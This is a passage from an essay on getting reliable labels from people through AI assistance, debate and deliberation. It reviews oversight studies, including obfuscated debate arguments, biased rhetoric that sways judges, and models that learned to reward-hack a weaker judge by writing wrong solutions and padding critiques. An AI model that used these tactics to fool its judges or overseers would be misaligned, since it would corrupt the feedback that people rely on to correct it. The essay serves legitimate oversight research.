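In a further round with more people per sentence, the majority vote of those who saw the quotations was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences. Combined with the AI's answers on the rest, this gave 91.3% accuracy overall. The evidence probably doesn't explain all of the two-point gain, because this round was open to people who had taken part before. In a later round, when the same pool had more practice, the combined system reached 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw the quotations. Showing people everything, including the confidence score, now lowered individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

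The researchers offered a bonus equal to the hourly rate to anyone who got at least 80% right. Unaided people then did better on the sentences the AI had got wrong, but people who saw its reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much.

### How close this comes to a disambiguation query

People usually get AI advice on questions where the AI tends to be right, so following it is a sensible habit. But a learner sends a disambiguation query only when its surviving rules disagree. The 280 hard sentences are the closest match to such queries in these experiments, because the AI's own attempts at them disagreed. Suppose the owner's assistant has only the information the learner has. Its verdict on the mirrored dog then depends on which surviving rule it happens to follow. If the owner adopts that verdict, her label gives the learner no new information, but the learner will treat it as new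 and delete the other rule.

The match is imperfect, since an assistant may know a lot about the case and still be unsure of the label. It could be certain that the mirrored dog will starve and unsure only whether the owner would call a dog healthy if its organs are sound but it has no food it can use. The assistant can then usefully tell her that the dog will starve, and she is the best person to decide whether it counts as healthy.

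The scoring also differs from what a cautious learner would want. Participants could say they were unable to assess a sentence, but Jain and colleagues asked them to avoid that answer and counted it as wrong.

A bigger difference is that the right answer in fact-checking doesn't depend on what the person being asked means by a word. A good quotation can settle whether phosphorus feeds algae, but not whether a dog that lives on imported mirror food is healthy in this owner's sense of the word.

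Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied labels that depend more on what a concept covers. In their study, 410 online workers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes from a list. The excerpts in the main experiment came from New Yorkers talking about Covid and vaccination, and the themes included "basing decisions on data". Some workers saw tags suggested by GPT-4, which they were free to ignore. Without suggestions, the workers' majority vote agreed with 40% of the tags GPT-4 would have chosen. With suggestions, agreement rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident. Workers without suggestions applied "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, while one of the assisted groups applied it to 19.

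Schroeder and colleagues think the model may have been using a different concept under the same name, and that the workers' labels moved towards it. The model's version could have been the better one, because the workers were applying themes that somebody else had written. The dog's owner is applying her own concept of health, so although she can misapply it, an assistant's usual sense of the word has no authority over hers.

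### Court files, where verdicts helped

AI verdicts don't always do harm. In a US civil court, a plaintiff can win by default if the defendant never responds, but someone still has to check the paperwork. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely. Court staff there spend about four minutes on each case. The researchers built an AI assistant that read each file, about 55 pages on average, and gave a verdict on each of seven legal requirements, with an explanation and quotations linked to the original page.

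Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Each group completed 204 case reviews. The assistant raised average accuracy per requirement by 5.3 percentage points, a relative improvement of 6.0%, and cut review time by 25.9%. It helped most with facts buried in the file. For example, errors about the balance of the debt when the original lender wrote it off fell by 62%.

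The students accepted some wrong verdicts that they would probably have caught alone, but they still caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Relying on the assistant usually helped, because it was more accurate alone than unaided students were on all seven requirements. The opposite was true for the hard sentences in the fact-checking study. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on most requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

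The time it takes to check evidence also matters. A student can check a quotation with a page number in seconds, while finding it might take minutes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. The mirrored dog's owner could likewise check a passage on enzymes against a textbook much faster than she could have thought of looking for it.

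When a student in the court study ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. A conservative learner has to avoid wrong yeses, so it should treat an unfinished answer as no label instead.

### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

Xu and colleagues, whose sub-questions failed so badly on deception, also tested a lighter kind of help on their 1,886 questions from nine sources. They showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This format seems well suited to disambiguation queries, which usually have two labels. On the questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points on the questions the model had got right, but the 5.3-point gain on the ones it had got wrong was not significant. People tended to settle on the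 first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

Across the full range of tasks, combining the model's answers with those of unaided people raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%. The study was much too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The model's confidence was a poor predictor of which questions these were, and was no better than chance on the deception questions.

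A larger follow-up found that people had more to contribute. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. Unaided people, voting in groups of three, got 62.5% right, and a Claude Sonnet model got 65.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so always picking the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%.

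Help seems to have removed much of this advantage. In one version, people saw the model's three best answers in random order, without seeing its confidence. On questions the model had got wrong, the groups' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. A revised version of the sub-question method, using a Gemini model, showed a similar drop, from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy changed by one or two percentage points in both cases, because people did better on the questions the models had got right. Shi and colleagues call these observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused the whole drop.

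Some questions were about whether an AI agent's plan was safe, which is close to what a cautious learner needs to know. Unaided groups correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. Accuracy on these plans fell to 81.2% with three suggested answers and to 84.9% with sub-questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Average accuracy would hide this tradeoff, which is bad for a conservative concept because judging an unsafe plan safe is a wrong yes.

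### Answering first, and advice that sometimes stays away

One remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to have the owner commit to an answer before she sees the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*, this reduces over-reliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three methods of this general kind failed in a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Committing first would not by itself correct the dog's owner, who would confidently write "healthy", but it would leave a record of her first answer. If she changed that answer after seeing the evidence, the learner could attribute the change to the evidence, which someone could then check.

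An assistant could also withhold its advice on some questions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with personal finance decisions. Compared with people whose AI always advised them, those who thought of themselves as experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes withheld it, and those who did not tended to accept less. All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. Accepting more advice on disambiguation queries might not be, because that advice may be wrong. The dog's owner would also be hard to place in either group, because she is the expert on what she wants for her dog but a beginner in biochemistry.

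### What the dog's owner should see

These results favour an assistant that withholds its own opinion. It would first ask the owner whether the mirrored dog is healthy and record her answer. Then it would explain that the dog could not digest its food, which is the fact that separates the surviving rules, and support each step of the explanation with a quotation she could open.

This shows a little more than the display that worked best for Jain and colleagues, which included no reasoning. Quotations about molecular handedness would mean very little to most dog owners, so somebody has to explain how they relate to the dog's food. In that study, reasoning without a verdict neither helped nor harmed significantly, so it seems wise to keep the reasoning to two or three steps that the owner can check.

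The assistant should not tell her whether the dog is healthy, or give a percentage for how sure it is. If it has doubts about the biology, it could show her the source that disagrees. She should be able to answer "cannot say" without penalty. It would also help to ask her separately whether she believes the dog will starve and whether she would call such a dog healthy. A biochemist could check her first answer, but the second is her own judgment, and a suggested label could do the most damage there. If she answers many queries, she should answer some without help, because the fact-checkers eventually stopped needing help.

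All of this assumes the assistant shows her the passage about food. It could instead quote ten accurate pages about sound organs and leave her as sure as she was at the start, which is one reason to consider giving the assistant an opponent.

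## Letting two AIs argue before the person decides

Ten accurate pages about healthy organs are less likely to decide the owner's answer if a second AI can reply to them. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge, here the dog's owner, chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

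### Narrowing the dispute to one step

The theoretical papers call the two AIs Alice and Bob. The learner asks whether the mirrored dog would be healthy. Alice answers yes, because all its organs work. Bob answers no, because the dog will starve. He doesn't dispute that the organs work, so the owner doesn't need to check them. Alice replies that the dog can live on ordinary dog food. Bob says its enzymes could not break down the protein in that food, and Alice says they could. They now disagree only about whether an enzyme can cut a protein of the opposite handedness, which the owner can look up in a textbook. An enzyme can't do this, so Bob wins this step, and because Alice's case depended on it, he wins the debate.

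When the owner split the question among copies of herself, one copy had to think to ask about food. Bob has seen the whole plan and has a reason to bring up food.

Alice could try to evade Bob's objections by changing what she means. She might first use "healthy" to mean that a dog can live a normal life, then, once Bob mentions food, say she meant only that it has sound organs. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a remedy called cross-examination, which came out of their experiments with human debaters. Whenever Alice makes a claim, the organizers save a copy of her, and Bob can later ask that copy what she meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute, so Alice has to commit to one meaning early or risk contradicting herself.

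Bob won because he knew where Alice's case was weak and because the owner could check the step they ended on, but either condition can fail.

### How small errors add up

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove theorems about this kind of narrowing. They model human judgment as an oracle that answers short questions. A procedure, such as a set of written instructions, reaches a verdict by consulting the oracle many times. One AI, Alice, claims that the procedure ends in "yes" and states where the computation stands halfway through. The other, Bob, picks the half that he thinks contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. Twenty halvings reduce a million-step computation to a single step, which is the only one the judge checks.

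The 2018 theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater does little more work than it would take to carry out the procedure, and the judge does far less. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Under suitable conditions, the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the procedure.

People don't always answer the same question the same way, so a more realistic O answers "yes" with some probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions include leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of people would see such a flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is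 close enough to three quarters.

"Close enough" allows small errors, which can add up. Suppose a verdict needs a thousand judgments to come out right and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong. At least one will go wrong about 63% of the time. The theorem for variable judgments therefore requires M to be K-Lipschitz, which limits how far the verdict can swing. For any other oracle O′ and any case,

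| P(M ends in "yes" with O) − P(M ends in "yes" with O′) | < K × (the largest gap between O and O′ on any single question)

If K is 2, shifting every human judgment by one percentage point moves the verdict by less than two points. Every procedure meets the condition for some K, but for a long chain in which every step matters, K can be about as large as the number of steps. The judge's work grows with the square of K, so the theorem is useful mainly for procedures whose verdicts do not depend heavily on any small group of judgments.

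Alice must also be able to lay out her argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this step-by-step version can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Unpacking only the disputed part would save the debaters a lot of work, but Bob would have to know which part to dispute.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

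Suppose the learner asks about a new arthritis drug for the dog. Both AIs have seen thousands of similar molecules and recognize that this one will damage the liver. Alice still argues that it is safe. She goes through ten thousand chemical reactions in the dog's body and claims, for each one, that the drug doesn't affect it. One of these claims is false, but neither AI knows which. Bob can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. The owner could check a hundred steps and probably find no errors.

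Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows the number has factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent who reliably knew which to dispute could use that knowledge to factor the number.

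They don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could probably convince a judge that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. They were more worried by debates between people on physics problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. For every physics problem they studied, they could construct false arguments that they couldn't tell apart from honest ones. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, then supports that claim in the same way. After ten such claims, a debater with the wrong answer has almost certainly said something false, but doesn't need to know which claims are false.

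Honest arguments can be long and delicate too. In one of the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small step to favour the right side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. If the drug were safe, an honest Alice might also need ten thousand steps, and a dishonest Bob could say that one of them was surely wrong, so the owner would see much the same debate either way. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless it has many flaws.

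### Putting odds on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for Bob to win without finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the part she picked, and a person judges the final step. In each round, Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error, but only if she named its direction correctly.

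In the harmful drug example, Alice might sort her ten thousand reactions into ten groups. Bob thinks one group contains an error, but neither he nor Alice knows which, so he gives each group a 90% chance of being right. Whichever group Alice picks is probably fine, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that group into ten in the same way, he will be off by about one point. Her rewards stay small because she can't show that any of his estimates is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists for any given Alice and needs only moderately more computing power than she does, provided each split has a small, fixed number of parts.

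Bob could use the same trick against a true claim, spreading his doubt so thinly that an honest Alice gains little by contradicting him. To rule this out, the proof requires stability. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each part's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the overall verdict has at most a probability ρε of changing, however the errors are related. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. The paper's July 2026 version corrects a mistake in an earlier definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

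Suppose "healthy" requires ten conditions to hold. If they all do, an error about any one of them changes the verdict, so under this definition ρ is 10. If one condition fails, the verdict changes only if the answer about that condition is wrong, so ρ is 1. A true "no" is therefore much less sensitive to errors than a true "yes", which is convenient for a cautious learner. In the theorem, the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice shrinks as 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. At a depth of five, that factor is about one in four thousand for a ρ of 4 and one in a million for a ρ of 10.

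The proof also assumes that an honest Alice can answer every sub-question in her own split. An AI that recognizes a safe drug from experience, but cannot say what each reaction will do, doesn't meet this condition. If an honest Alice has no stable split that she can answer, she may lose even when she is right. A dishonest Alice still can't expect to win by obfuscation, because that half of the proof doesn't require her split to be stable or answerable. This asymmetry suits a learner that should accept only clear instances, as long as it treats such a loss as an abstention rather than a "no". Failing to establish that a drug is safe does not establish that it is harmful, and a wrong "no" can also make the learner delete a correct rule.

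The theorem holds only on average over some distribution of questions, which is a weakness because a learner that seeks out cases on which its surviving rules disagree is unlikely to ask average questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. After Alice splits her claim, Bob can either show that the split is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or choose a part to dispute. If Alice claims that two thirds of studies support her when at most half do, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of those she lists, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she claims 50 out of 99, a single error could decide the matter, and he would have to check all 50. The new rules make her lose for relying on such a narrow majority.

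Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question. The paper also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such problems if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's answers but no information about how they reach them.

### People as judges

None of these theorems shows that an actual person will choose the right side after reading a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 human judgments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from molecules of the opposite handedness). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, each taking three turns of at most 100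 words. Participants chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the topic.

| What people did | Correct before, % | Correct after, % |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Questioned a single advocate | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Read a debate, then took a majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
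| Read a debate, then took a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, as were both gains from voting. The single advocate produced no gain. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had about 90 people and the advocate group about 80, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance. The voting results also came from regrouping existing answers, not from new juries. Because 57.6% is not far above a coin toss, a learner that deletes rules based on one such answer would often delete the right one.

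The third row shows whether people who changed their minds in a debate applied the correction to a related question. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit transfers. However, 58.4% was not significantly above chance, and the scores before and after come from different questions. The dog's owner might learn from a debate that the mirrored dog would starve, and still answer the next query, about a mirrored cat, incorrectly.

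People's stated confidence was more useful. When the researchers pooled individual judgments from the debate and group discussion conditions, people were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. Accuracy rose to 74.0% for judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. At a threshold of 85 it was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the judgments remained. A learner could treat the rest as "cannot say", although a quarter of the labels it kept would still be wrong. Discussing the debate in a group afterwards did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

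AI judges gave mixed results. With no beliefs planted beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When copies of the same model discussed a case, those in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they switched away from a correct answer somewhat more often than from a wrong one.

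*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such differences. In its experiments on code and logic puzzles, one AI proposed an answer, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping the judge from endorsing wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarize its objections rather than check them. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the results fit the mirrored dog example, where one good objection from Bob might help as much as a long exchange.

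### Length, jargon and who speaks first

A judge may also side with a debater for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. One AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the 68 debates, the researchers had one side's arguments rewritten to exploit a common bias. The rewritten arguments might repeat an early framing, run longer, use technical jargon or contain a logical fallacy. This sometimes helped the true accusation and sometimes the false one.

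The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four methods shifted verdicts in that direction, but none had a statistically significant effect on its own. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a biased argument. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, which implies that participants overall chose it a little under 60% of the time. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so less carefully chosen rhetoric might shift verdicts less.

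Speaking order seems to have mattered more than any of the rhetoric. People were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second. They chose the biased side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. The owner could easily face the same problem, since one of the AIs arguing about her dog has to speak first. One precaution would be to show the debate to two groups of people in opposite orders and leave the case unlabelled if their verdicts differ. This works only when other people can judge in her place, as they can on a question about enzymes.

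Liu and colleagues also read the explanations that 242 participants gave for their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for those who focused on things like motive. More careful people may have been more likely to focus on physical evidence, so it isn't clear that telling everyone to focus on it would help. The result is consistent with the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which people did best when they were shown quotations without a verdict.

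### Debate as a training signal

Liu and colleagues told their AIs to use biased arguments. An AI trained on debate outcomes might learn to use them on its own, because it gets the same reward for fooling the judge as for being right. This would be reward hacking, in which a system learns to raise its score without doing the task better.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. In this training, they used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. When the judge saw the solutions alone, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it in that role when the judge rejected the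 solution. The judge remained accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when training on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, since nobody without an answer key would know when to stop training.

The critic could also cheat. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this but made some objections harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably lead models to hack the judge unless designers add such restrictions.

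A critic like this would lead the dog's owner to answer "no" every time. A learner that only needed to avoid accepting bad cases could still work for a while, but the false objections would eventually make it discard rules that described healthy dogs correctly. The researchers could measure all of this against the experiment's answer keys, but the owner's concept of health has no answer key, so it would be hard to detect a debater that had learned to exploit her.

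### When the last step has no settled answer

The theorems about debate take human judgment on the smallest steps as the standard of truth, so the correct verdict is by definition the one the procedure reaches when it consults O. If the owner misreads the textbook sentence about enzymes, her mistake becomes part of O, and an honest debate will reproduce its consequences. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* tries to drop this assumption for a person talking to a single AI. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly, and somebody must supply both rates for each use.

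In a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving suggests making debate tolerate some human error. He assumes people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may then overrule the human answer on up to that fraction of questions, and Alice has to win with an argument that still holds when he does. It is hard to decide which set of questions the fraction should be measured over. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer almost every dispute into that 1%. A learner that asks about mirror-image dogs has already moved some way toward such questions. Bowkis and colleagues also think that debate, like splitting, may fail when pieces of evidence share an error.

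A commenter on Irving's post asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving suggested that more people with more expertise and more time can sometimes produce better answers, an approach that could work for the enzymes.

Debate would not settle whether a dog that lives on imported mirror-image food is healthy. Alice and Bob could agree on all the chemistry and narrow their dispute to this one short question, which is what debate is supposed to achieve, but the owner's concept of health may not determine the answer.

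The theory would still apply. In the caffeine example, Alice could predict that half of all raters would call the dog healthy, and win if half of them did. This would show how people divide over the word, but the learner needs this owner's concept. If the judge asked only the owner, whichever answer she happened to give would be correct by definition. The proof gives no reason to prefer one label to the other, or to think she meant either when she gave her examples.

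The format also pushes her towards a label. Barnes and Christiano have the debaters argue over which of two answers is better, to avoid arguments about whether ambiguous claims are "true". That is sensible for a vague question about icebergs, but an owner who must choose between "healthy" and "not healthy" will produce a label whether or not her concept supports one. Each AI will also give her reasons to extend the concept to fit its answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even honest debaters can steer a judge by choosing which true claims to make. A third debater could argue for "cannot say", and would win if neither of the others could point to anything in her examples or instructions that settled the case. She might still want to settle it herself, but six short speeches would give her little to base that decision on.

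## Longer deliberation and idealized reflection

If six short speeches are too little to go on, the owner could take longer by spending a weekend discussing the dog on imported mirror food with other people, writing out her reasons, or talking it over with a patient interviewer. Researchers have studied people doing each of these things. Extra thought often changed their answers, but it is much harder to tell whether the answers improved. Other proposals rely instead on what an idealized version of the person would conclude with far more time and help than anyone has.

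### A weekend in Dallas

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people fill in a questionnaire, discuss the issues under good conditions and then fill it in again. For this poll, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019 discussing politics. They read briefing papers checked by experts with opposing views, met in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts. Nobody asked them to reach agreement, and they gave their final answers in confidence. Another 844 voters filled in both questionnaires without attending.

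The questionnaire covered 47 policy proposals, 26 of which split the parties sharply. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% before the weekend to 34% afterwards. Republican support for DACA, which protects people brought into the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. Democrats did not always move towards the Republicans, and their opposition to admitting fewer refugees grew from 58% to 75%. The voters who stayed at home hardly changed their views.

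The briefing papers probably don't explain these shifts on their own. Fishkin and colleagues point out that information changed few opinions when earlier deliberative polls tested it separately. By contrast, one fact would probably settle the owner's answer about the mirrored dog with nothing to eat. The dog on imported food is more like a policy question, because the owner can know all the facts and still have to decide how much each one matters. A weekend of discussion might well change her answer, in a direction that depends partly on what the other twelve people in her group care about.

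Refugee policy questions have no answer key, so we cannot judge from the poll whether the Sunday answers were better than the Thursday ones. Group discussion brought no gain in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, where answers could be checked.

The Sunday answers may not last either. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), the participants eventually went back to their old views. Some effects seem more durable: Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, a paper on using AI to support public deliberation, cite evidence of lasting reductions in hostility between the parties. But a learner needs the label, and if it deleted a rule on Sunday, it might be relying on an opinion the owner held for only a few months. It could instead ask her again later and act only if she gave the same label. This would filter out passing opinions,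 but not a factual error she repeats.

### Jams and posters

Thinking harder about your own reasons can make your answers worse. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students tasted five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the other half wrote about how they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of the students who had analysed their reasons had a correlation of 0.11 with those of expert tasters, compared with 0.55 for the other group.

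In a second experiment, 243 students chose university courses. Analysing their reasons again led them away from expert opinion, and so did rating every feature of every course. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, while rating everything makes the options look more alike than they are.

Expert opinion is an odd standard for whether someone likes a jam. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* adds that most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have been relying on muddled memories. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons right after each tasting and agreed better with the experts, but that is too few people to show much. The article is equally sceptical of the opposite advice, to stop thinking and sleep on it. In an experiment with almost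 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether they deliberated, did puzzles or answered at once.

A later experiment used a better standard, people's own satisfaction. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, let 43 women students choose a poster to take home. Two posters were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous pictures of animals. Among students who had not analysed their reasons, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had. The researchers telephoned about 25 days later and asked, for example, whether the poster was on the wall and what price the student would sell it for. The students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied, although they had liked their chosen posters just as much on the day. Wilson and colleagues think that the reasons people could easily put into words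 had temporarily replaced their usual way of judging pictures.

Much of the owner's concept of a healthy dog is also hard to put into words. If the learner makes her justify a label, she may give too much weight to things that are easy to name, such as organs and life expectancy. This could help with the mirrored dog, because its healthy appearance misleads her. But it could distort her answer about the dog on imported food, where only her own sense of "healthy" matters. It would be safer to get her label before asking for her reasons.

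Wilson and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which analysing their reasons changed the attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of people who knew a lot. This is a problem for disambiguation queries, which tend to involve cases the answerer knows little about.

### An interviewer that suggests definitions

Deliberative polls need venues, trained moderators and payments to participants, so they rarely involve more than a few hundred people. Enríquez and colleagues suggest that a language model could prompt people to reflect in one or a few short exchanges. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had already tested a similar way to teach an AI what a particular person means by a word.

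Their system shows the user a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour and asks her to label each one and explain why. A language model guesses which features she is using and suggests others she could consider. She replies that they matter or that they don't, and she can revise her labels. The system then looks for the case on which its own prediction is least certain, which is the case with the highest value of

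U = 1 − |p(yes) − p(no)|

and asks her about that one. This last step is a disambiguation query in all but name.

In the first study, 21 people judged whether a computer-controlled agent was behaving "respectfully" as it picked apples in an orchard it shared with three others. The conversation took about 16 minutes, and then each person labelled 50 more scenarios. The system's predictions had a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective conversation. In a second study, nine people considered whom a self-driving car should endanger, and the figures were 65% and 53%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. A small neural network trained on 30 ordinary labels from each person did better in that study, reaching 79%, though the conversational system had used only six examples. In the orchard study, the same kind of network reached only 59%.

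Participants meant very different things by "respectful". Blair and colleagues counted 12 features that participants used, and only one pair of participants used the same set. One person cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own quarter of the orchard, while others combined seven features. Their definitions also changed during the conversation, as five participants reconsidered what they meant after seeing the alternatives the system suggested.

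The 68% is hard to interpret because participants labelled the 50 scenarios after the conversation, so the score measures how well the system predicted the definition they had by then. If the system had talked someone into a new definition, she would have applied it to the test scenarios too, and the system would have looked accurate. Labels from before and after the conversation would have shown whether the system had learned participants' definitions or changed them. The same could happen to the dog's owner if an interviewer asked whether it mattered to her that a dog depends on foreign deliveries. This might be a new thought to her, and she might find it convincing and apply it consistently from then on.

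### Considered judgment

No real person can follow up every question that bears on her answer, but a definition can include someone who does. Christiano, who proposed HCH as a way to specify a person's enlightened judgment, also described a close relative of it that he calls considered judgment. The owner receives a question Q and has a few days to answer it. She can read, run experiments, write programs and talk to friends. She can also use a function J, which takes any question and immediately returns an answer. R[Q | J] is the answer she gives at the end, and R[J] is the function that returns this answer for every Q. J is her considered judgment when

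J = R[J]

In other words, if she could consult J and spent a few days on any question, she would give the answer J already gives. Christiano describes this as a reflective equilibrium, because further reflection would not change her views.

At least one such J always exists if its answers can be random. Christiano limits questions and answers to files of at most a gigabyte, so the number of possible files is finite and J is a finite table of probabilities. A small change in those probabilities makes only a small change in how she answers. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that some table maps to itself.

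Without randomness, J might have no consistent answer. Suppose the owner answers a question by asking J the same question and reporting the opposite. J's answer has to match the owner's, so it can't always be "yes" or always be "no". But if J says "yes" with probability p, the owner says "yes" with probability 1 − p, and these probabilities are equal when p is one half.

The theorem does not guarantee that J is any good. If she instead asks J whether the mirrored dog is healthy and copies the reply, then "healthy", "not healthy" and every random mixture of the two satisfy the equation. Christiano gives an example from chess, in which someone analyses positions without realizing that a game can return to an earlier one. The value of a position may then depend on itself, in which case any value is consistent.

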